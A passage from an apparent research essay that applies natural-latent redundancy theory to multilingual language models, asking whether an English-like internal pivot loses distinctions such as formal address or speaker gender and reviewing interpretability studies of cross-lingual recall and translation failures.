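Neither option is a natural latent, and no exact natural latent exists. Any exact mediator would have to determine $B$, because the French and German texts both determine it. If that mediator were also redundant, the English text would determine the mediator and therefore $B$, but the English text does not determine $B$. A post on natural latents, *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, describes the general pattern, a range in which changing how much information a latent variable contains reduces one error but increases the other.

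Over French and German alone, the message together with its form of address is a natural latent. It stops being one when English is added to the set, because English "you" does not mark the distinction. The same happens with the distinction between elder and younger brothers, which Chinese and Japanese words mark and English "brother" does not. These are facts about the languages and do not depend on any language model. A model is at fault only if it fails to carry the distinction from French to German when both texts contain it.

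English usually does better than the idealised version because it can express formality in other ways. *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* mentions clues such as "sir" or a person's profession. If these clues let a reader guess the form correctly 80% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits instead of 1. Human translators face the same problem. According to *Social deixis in the translation of dramatic discourse*, the characters in Sartre's play *Huis Clos* constantly switch between "tu" and "vous" as they try to establish their roles. English versions are less explicit and have to signal the relationships by other means. Conversely, the German translator of Pinter's *The Caretaker* has to choose between "du" and "Sie" where the English has only "you".

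Cabrera and Niehues (2023) studied a real case with grammatical gender in *Gender Lost In Translation*. They translated 278 sentences in each direction between French and Italian, using models that had not been trained on this language pair. Each model translated both directly, relying on its hidden states, and through a written sentence in a bridge language. The bridge language was English, German or Spanish, and every training pair included it.

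Pivoting through English should lose gender information in some sentences but not others. When a woman says "I felt alienated", the French and Italian adjectives show her gender but the English one doesn't. In "my dad felt alienated", the noun shows the gender in English too. Cabrera and Niehues found that for sentences about the speaker, a bridge language with more gender marking made explicit pivoting fairer between the genders, and eventually fairer than direct translation. They also found that training methods that make hidden states less language-specific reduced the bias towards masculine forms in direct translation.

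The mediation argument predicts the first result, because a written English sentence loses the gender that a Spanish one can often keep. The second result suggests that a shared space doesn't have to discard distinctions that English lacks. Both results come from dedicated translation models, so neither shows what a large language model does in its middle layers.

Braun's test of Japanese honorifics comes closer. At layer 15 of 28 in TinySwallow, a linear classifier identified the appropriate level of politeness with 96% balanced accuracy, and changing the context changed the model's preferred wording in 93% of items. If the accuracy holds beyond the 56 test items, the classifier's output leaves at most about 0.24 bits of uncertainty about the politeness level. But the prompts describe who is speaking to whom, such as a junior employee addressing a client's senior manager. English can express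 that too, so an English-only state could have passed the test. A harder test would use texts in which only the verb forms show the relationship.

### When translation adds errors

Even content that English expresses easily can be lost if the model translates badly. Take a concept with two equally likely values, such as whether someone accepts or declines an invitation. Suppose a model misreads it 1% of the time when the input is English. For another language, the model first converts the input into English, and this reverses the meaning 10% of the time. The final reading is wrong if exactly one of the two steps goes wrong:

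$$0.10 \times 0.99 + 0.90 \times 0.01 = 0.108$$

The total is slightly less than 11% because the two mistakes occasionally cancel out. An error rate of 1% corresponds to 0.08 bits of uncertainty, and one of 10.8% corresponds to 0.49 bits. For an exact mediator, the theorem therefore gives

$$H(\Lambda \mid M) \le 0 + 0.08 + 0.49 \approx 0.57 \text{ bits}$$

The guarantee is weak because the concept contains only 1 bit, but it isn't overly pessimistic. The model's final reading of the other language's text is an allowed mediator between the two readings, and it leaves 0.49 bits of uncertainty.

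*Neural Machine Translation with Pivot Languages* describes the same problem in explicit pivot systems, where mistakes in the first translation carry over into the second. The 10% error causes the damage, not the use of English as the intermediary. With a perfect first step, both languages would have an error of 0.08 bits, as in the faithful translation above.

The redundancy condition measures only accuracy, so treating the languages equally wouldn't guarantee a tighter bound. A model that misread both languages 6% of the time would have an error of 0.33 bits for each. Its error on its worst language would be smaller than the pivot model's, but the theorem's bound would be weaker, at 0.65 bits.

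### Each language alone, or all the others together

The condition so far is *strong redundancy*, which requires each language alone to determine the concept. *Weak redundancy* only requires that the concept remain recoverable when any one language is missing:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1, \dots, X_{i-1}, X_{i+1}, \dots, X_n) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

Weak redundancy is much easier to satisfy. Suppose each of five languages conveys a one-bit concept with a 10% error rate, and the errors are independent. A single language leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, but any four together leave only 0.08, because the majority is still right when one of them is wrong.

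The form of address in French, German and English also shows the difference, because it is weakly but not strongly redundant. If any one of the three languages is missing, French or German still reveals it, but English alone doesn't.

Wentworth and Lorell use a similar distinction for a die with an unknown bias. Any 999 of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, but a single roll gives very little information about it. They recommend grouping the rolls into two halves, each of which is enough for a good estimate. Grouping languages would be more problematic, because if one group contained English and Swahili, its success would not show anything about what Swahili conveys by itself.

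This affects what researchers can learn by removing English, which can mean several things:

- **Leaving English out of the inputs.** This tests one part of weak redundancy, namely whether the other languages together convey the concept. Patching in a concept averaged over several non-English languages is a test of this kind. It can succeed even if each of those languages is unreliable by itself.
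- **Training without English.** This produces a different model. The shared space that formed in the model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without English shows that sharing doesn't need English. It doesn't show how well French alone conveys a concept in a model that does have a dominant language.
- **Removing the English-like part of a hidden state.** This tests whether a working model depends on that part. If the model fails, the removed part mattered, but it may have been a language-neutral concept that the lens labels with an English word.

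To test strong redundancy, researchers have to give the model one language at a time and measure how much of the same content they can recover. Leaving English out is neither necessary nor sufficient for this test.

### Does a pivot undermine redundancy?

No one seems to have published an argument that a dominant language breaks the redundancy condition, but research on related questions could be used to argue for or against this claim.

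The argument that an English-like intermediary breaks the redundancy condition depends on what later layers can use. If they use only the part of a hidden state that resembles English, distinctions that English lacks would be lost to them, even if the full hidden state identifies the French prompt exactly. Mistakes in the conversion would also affect every later step. English text would avoid both problems, so the disadvantage would fall on all the other languages and would probably be largest for those with the least training text. A model could then translate common words well and still fail the condition for anything subtle or rare.

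Howe and Wingate's results make this more plausible. Their models could translate almost perfectly between two versions of a text and still fail to combine what they had learned from each. A real model might likewise be able to translate Swahili into English but, when working in Swahili, not make full use of what it had learned from English text.

A good reply to the first part of this argument is that a transformer doesn't have to choose between the English version and the original. Each layer adds to the hidden state, and attention in later layers can still draw on the states at the French words. A model can also use both versions when the pivot is written out in the prompt. Czech and Polish past-tense verbs show the speaker's gender, but an English verb such as "washed" doesn't. *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023) describes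 a pilot in which the model translated into Polish from the Czech source together with an English translation. In the paper's example, all the Polish verbs had the right gender, which shows that a model given an English version can still use the source. But the English text didn't add much, since evaluators saw no clear advantage over direct translation across 200 pairs.

There is also some evidence that middle layers keep more than English words. For example, Brinkmann and colleagues found grammatical gender features across languages.

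The argument from Howe and Wingate's results is harder to answer, but it doesn't really count against pivots. Every version had the same share of the text, so none was dominant, and the models failed because they learned the versions separately. If a model does badly in a language because it has learned too little of it and can't draw on the others, a pivot could even help. Suppose that reading Swahili without help from English would give a 25% error rate on the accept-or-decline question. That leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.49 on the route through English. The pivot would then reduce the redundancy error, though Swahili would still be far behind English.

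On balance, redundancy is compatible with an English-anchored shared space and with a lexical pivot that translates accurately. The condition may fail only if the later layers depend on an English rendering that is often wrong or omits something the other languages share. Activation patching could test directly for such an omission. While a model translates a French sentence with "tu" into German, researchers could replace the middle-layer states over the French words with those from the same sentence with "vous". If the German changes from "du" to "Sie" and otherwise stays the same, the middle layers carry the distinction in a form the later layers use, even if every word decoded from them with the lens is English.

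## How well the same content is recovered from different languages

Redundancy depends on the weakest language, so it isn't enough for a model to work well in English and French. The studies closest to this question measure accuracy, though measuring redundancy errors in bits would be the obvious check. Researchers ask a model the same question in several languages, count the right answers, and look for the layer where the errors arise. The layer matters because a model that doesn't understand the Telugu word for "cat" has failed to recover the concept from Telugu, whereas redundancy may still hold if the model has the concept but can't produce the Marathi word.

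### The same facts in many languages

In *PolyFact* (2026), von Rad, Arts and colleagues turned 58,807 Wikidata facts into multiple-choice questions, each in 12 languages and with four options, so guessing would score 25%. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on 2,039 of these facts. OLMo-2, which is mainly English, chose the right option 46.7% of the time in nine languages with plenty of training text (including English) and 37.5% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. The more multilingual Qwen-2.5 scored 54.2% and 42.3% in the same two groups of languages.

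OLMo-2 got only 1.7% of the facts right in all 12 languages, and Qwen-2.5 got 5.3%. This very strict score is the behavioural one most like redundancy, because a single weak language is enough to fail a fact. If success in one language were independent of success in the others, the averages above imply that fewer than 0.006% of facts would pass for OLMo-2 and about 0.03% for Qwen-2.5. Both models therefore succeed in all the languages together far more often than they would by chance. Shared knowledge would explain this, but so would a tendency to pick the most famous option in every language.

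The gaps are wider when the model has to write the answer itself. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) introduced KLAR, a set of 2,619 such questions in 17 languages. When von Rad and colleagues gave OLMo-2 the KLAR questions that don't overlap with their own, it answered 62.9% correctly in English, but 9.8% in Chinese, 8.1% in Japanese and 7.9% in Arabic.

*Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris?" The model answered 23.0% correctly in English, 20.0% in Italian, 10.0% in Japanese and 8.8% in Hebrew. Since it got most questions wrong even in English, much of the problem isn't due to the language of the question.

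### Reading, retrieval and output

To answer a Chinese question about the capital of Canada, a model must understand the question (reading), find the answer (retrieval), and write 渥太华, the Chinese name for Ottawa (output). The question specifies "the capital of Canada" but doesn't contain "Ottawa", so a model can recover everything in the text without knowing the answer.

A retrieval failure counts against redundancy if the concept we ask about is the answer, because each language then has to lead the model to Ottawa. It does not count if the concept is the meaning of the question, since the model then only has to read the question correctly. An output failure is compatible with redundancy in both cases.

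### Right concept, wrong word

Wang and colleagues studied facts that Llama-2-7B and BLOOM-560M got right in English but wrong in another language. They used the logit lens to track the right answer in both languages and the model's eventual wrong answer. In the middle layers, the right answers rose in rank much as they do when the model answers correctly. The wrong answer overtook them only in the final layers. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, for example, Llama-2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but wrote 多伦多 (Toronto).

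They then tried skipping the final layers by fitting a linear map for each language from a late layer (layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2) to the final hidden state, using 25 correctly answered questions per relation. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. The examples used for fitting were already right, so the gain must come from questions the full model got wrong. For those questions, the late hidden state contained enough information to produce the right word, but the remaining layers changed the answer to a wrong one.

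But the gain amounts to only about 15% of the errors. The layer-by-layer curves don't show how common output failures are either, because they average over facts the models already knew in English.

In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of output failures in single-word translation. They asked Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. At each of the last ten layers, they decoded the answer with the logit lens and checked it against translations in all the languages except the source. If an earlier layer had the right word in any of those languages but the final answer was wrong, they counted the error as an output failure.

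| Input language | Aya-23: right concept at an intermediate layer | Aya-23: share of failures at output | Llama-3.1: share of failures at output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 76.1% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 25.3% | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Output failures made up more than half of all failures for 65% of language pairs in Aya-23 and 78% in Llama-3.1. They were most common when the target language had little training text, reaching 91.1% for Spanish to Marathi in Llama-3.1. In a smaller test with four language pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 had similar intermediate accuracy to the 8-billion one but got more final answers right, so its advantage was in producing the words rather than finding the concepts.

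The count is generous because a match at any layer in any of 35 languages is enough. It still suits the question of redundancy fairly well, because a concept can count as recovered without appearing in English. English accounted for only 48.5% of the correct intermediate answers in Llama-3.1 and 30.7% in Aya-23.

Output failures account for a smaller share of errors in factual recall. Lu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 fact triples across six languages, and it answered 21.3% correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer appeared in the middle layers but the model didn't convert it into the target language. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer was never the top prediction. Bafna and colleagues tested word translation, which doesn't require a model to retrieve a fact, and this probably explains most of the difference between the results. But Lu and colleagues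 looked only for English answers, so they would have missed a concept that decoded as French or Chinese.

An intervention by Lu and colleagues supports their account of the 21.7%. They averaged the hidden states for prompts that ask for a translation, subtracted the average for factual questions, and added the difference at layer 21. For questions where the correct English answer had appeared in the middle layers, the share of correct final answers rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. The added vector was the same for every question and language, so it couldn't have supplied the answers.

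### Failures in reading the input

The Telugu row of the table shows unequal recovery most clearly. The concepts and target languages were the same as for Spanish, but the right concept appeared at an intermediate layer of Aya-23 only 25.3% of the time, because the model couldn't identify the meaning of most of the Telugu words. Llama-3.1 did much better, with a final accuracy of 31.6% from Telugu and 39.8% from Spanish, although its developers don't list Telugu as a supported language either. The loss therefore depends on the model rather than on Telugu itself.

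Intermediate accuracy reflects more than how well a model understands the input. With Spanish input, Aya-23 scored 32.9 points lower when the target was Amharic than when it was English, but how well a model understands a Spanish word shouldn't depend that much on the target language. The comparison between Spanish and Telugu is safer because it uses the same target languages for both.

In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the subject of a question with its English name and left the rest in the original language. Models then recalled more facts and gave more consistent answers across languages. The researchers conclude that models often fail to map a name in another language to the shared concept. But the English name may also be a better retrieval cue. A model could recognise a country's Arabic name and still find facts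 about the country more easily when given its English name.

### Failures between reading and output

Lu and colleagues' 78.3% includes facts that the model doesn't know in any language, so it doesn't measure how much knowledge is lost between languages. But the model did have some of the knowledge. To answer a question about a country's religion, the model has to bring the concept of "religion" to the last position. At layer 16, the lens showed the English word for the relation there in 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages. Lu and colleagues then averaged the hidden state over prompts with five solved examples and added the result at layer 3. This improved both the transfer of the relation to the last position and the retrieval of English answers.

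Used together, this vector and the translation vector raised accuracy by 19 points on average. Neither vector was specific to a fact, a relation or a language, so for the questions that the model answered correctly only with the vectors, it must already have processed the question well enough and stored the answer, but failed to use the two together.

Sun and colleagues traced one such failure. When asked about Anna Faris in Italian, Qwen2.5 retrieved Canada instead of the United States and answered "Toronto". Her name is spelled the same in Italian, so the model probably didn't misread it. They found an attention head that drew on neurons for America when the question was in English but on neurons for Canada when it was in Italian. When they strengthened the America neurons tenfold and suppressed the Canada ones, the model answered "Washington" to the Italian question, so the knowledge was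 available in Italian but the model had failed to retrieve it.

They also retrained only the 40 most important attention heads, using 2,000 Japanese examples. Accuracy in Japanese doubled to 20.3%, and the average over eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%. I don't think this locates the fault as precisely as they suggest. English improved too, from 23.0% to 27.4%, so the training seems to have taught the model something about two-step questions in general. Retraining the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised the average to 17.6%, about two thirds of the gain from retraining the top 40.

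### What finetuning changes

Harrasse and colleagues finetuned a small multilingual model on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared its features before and after. The idea is that the features that change as the model improves at a language show what it previously handled poorly.

The largest changes were in the late layers. In the last layer, the features that changed most made words in the finetuned language more likely, and they became stronger overall. In the early layers, more features helped join pieces of words. This matters most for Arabic, where joining split words occupied the layers up to layer 3. The researchers give over 40 example circuits, some of which show that activating the changed features helped the model retrieve the right answer.

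Their explanation for poor performance outside English has three parts, which fit the stages above quite well. Split words make the input harder to process. In the middle layers, the groups of multilingual features are sometimes weak. For example, the features for men and women were missing when the mostly English model processed Arabic. In the late layers, faint features make it harder to produce the right word.

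The comparison can't show how much each part contributes. Finetuning on Arabic text makes Arabic words more likely whatever caused the original errors, and this is easiest to do near the output. We would therefore expect large changes in the last layers even if most errors came from encoding the input.

### Does it help to stick to one internal language?

Results from von Rad and colleagues suggest that a dominant language does not interfere with recovery from the others. If it did, pulling a model further towards that language should make the gaps worse. The researchers compared several ways of training models to answer consistently, including CM-Align, which anchors every language to the model's behaviour in English. In the mainly English OLMo-2, CM-Align raised accuracy on KLAR by 11.8 points in languages used in training and by 8.9 points in ten others, more than any other method did.

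In Qwen-2.5, CM-Align gained only 5.6 and 3.2 points, while a method that has no anchor language and rewards right answers across all 12 languages gained 9.4 and 8.2. English therefore seems to be a good anchor for a model that already relies on it, and less useful for other models. With the reward method, OLMo-2 also ended up with 38% more English-specific neurons and better recall in most other languages. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that more English inside a model means less of other languages.

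Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, asked whether models do better when their internal language is consistent. They used the logit lens to find the leading language at each layer in the second half of the model. Their score measures how sharply the lens output changes between neighbouring layers when the leading language isn't the candidate language. A low score means high consistency. To disrupt the internal language, they put text about Japan, China or the English-speaking world before each question, filling 20% to 100% of the model's maximum input length.

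Ozaki and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as inconsistency in the models' internal language rose, which would give a negative correlation. For questions about geography and culture, with both the question and the added text in English, the correlation was −0.97 in LLM-jp-3, −0.25 in Qwen2.5 and +0.98 in Gemma3. The researchers conclude that a consistent internal language isn't always necessary for good performance, because models can adapt to the target language near the final layers.

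The experiment can't establish much beyond that. Each correlation comes from only five points. Gemma3's correlation of +0.98 reflects tiny differences in the consistency score, which stayed at 0.02 to two decimal places while accuracy fell from 29% to 12%. A long irrelevant text also makes any question harder, so even a reliable negative correlation wouldn't show that the change of internal language lowered accuracy. And a model could use English consistently while losing half of a Japanese text's content.

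### Distinctions that English doesn't mark

The studies above don't test content that is hard to express in English, which an English pivot is most likely to lose. Bafna and colleagues began with 400 English words, so every concept in their test has an English word. Sun and colleagues translated their questions from English, and capitals and religions are as easy to name in English as in any other language.

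Few studies seem to have directly tested how well the middle layers keep distinctions that the input language makes but English lacks. Braun's politeness prompts described relationships that English can express too. Jung and colleagues cite kinship errors from finished translations, which don't show where the loss occurred. Neither they nor Dumas and colleagues studied untranslatable words in the middle layers.

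Brinkmann and colleagues found shared gender features in a middle layer, which is the best evidence that such distinctions survive there. But a noun's gender often differs between languages. The word for "moon" is feminine in French ("la lune") and masculine in German ("der Mond"), so a model shouldn't carry its gender from one to the other. The gender of a speaker, which French adjectives can show, would be a better test.

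In an example from Schut and colleagues, the logit lens showed the English pronoun "they" while the model was writing Dutch. Such decoding alone wouldn't show whether the model had lost a distinction that English doesn't make. If "tu" and "vous" both decoded as "you", the model could still keep the difference between them elsewhere in the hidden state.

Kinship terms would make a good test of whether the middle layers lose distinctions that English does not mark. Researchers could give a model Chinese sentences that differ only in whether they mention an elder brother (哥哥) or a younger one (弟弟), with no other clue to age, and train a classifier on the middle layers to tell them apart. They could then do the same for brothers and sisters, a distinction that English does mark. If the classifier were wrong 1% of the time for brothers and sisters but 20% of the time for elder and younger brothers,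 the model would be losing a distinction that English lacks. If both error rates were low, the middle layers would be preserving this distinction even though English does not mark it.

### From accuracy to redundancy error

Accuracy limits redundancy error from above but not from below. For a question with $K$ options and an error rate $e$, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

$$H(\Lambda \mid h) \le H_b(e) + e \log_2(K-1)$$

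where $\Lambda$ is the right option, $h$ stands for the hidden states, and $H_b(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. With four options and 50% accuracy, the limit is 1.79 bits. The true value could also be zero, if the hidden states identify the right option every time and the last layers spoil half of the answers.

For Qwen-2.5's results on *PolyFact*, the formula gives an upper limit on the redundancy error of 1.72 bits for the nine languages with more training text and 1.90 bits for the other three. With no information about the answer, the uncertainty would be 2 bits. Because the formula gives only upper limits, the 12-point gap in accuracy doesn't establish that the redundancy errors differ, though it would be surprising if they didn't.

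Accuracy also depends on how researchers ask and score the questions. When Tamo and colleagues gave Qwen-3-32B maths problems with English instructions, it solved 57% of them but wrote only 7% of its answers in the intended language. If scoring had required both, its accuracy would have been 7% at most. On a reading test, BLOOM-7.1B gave 98% of its answers in the intended language but scored about 4 out of 100.

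Further training can make a model worse at writing out facts that it still stores. When von Rad and colleagues trained OLMo-2 on parallel translations, its accuracy on KLAR, which requires written answers, fell by 7.5 points in the seven main languages, while its multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed.

A direct measurement of redundancy error could avoid most of these problems:

1. Choose content that the text itself determines, such as whether someone accepts an invitation, instead of a fact the model has to know already.
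2. Write parallel texts in each language, and have native speakers confirm that every version makes the content clear. Otherwise, a poor translation would look like a failure of the model.
3. Give the model one language at a time and save the hidden states at every layer.
4. Train a separate classifier for each language and layer, with equal amounts of data, and test it on new texts. Its average value of $-\log_2 r(\Lambda \mid h)$, where $r$ is the probability it gives to the true content, is an estimate in bits.
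5. Patch the states into other prompts to check that the model's later layers can use the same information.

Each language needs its own classifier because one trained on English states might fail on Swahili states even if one trained on Swahili would do well. The estimated error is still an upper limit, since a better classifier might recover more of the content. But if the Swahili error were low at layer 8 and high at layer 16, while the English error stayed low, the Swahili content would have become harder to recover between those layers, which is where an English pivot should have this effect.

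The test would also need many texts. With 56 items, the number in Braun's politeness test, a single mistake changes the accuracy by almost 2 points, which is too coarse to tell a small redundancy error from none.
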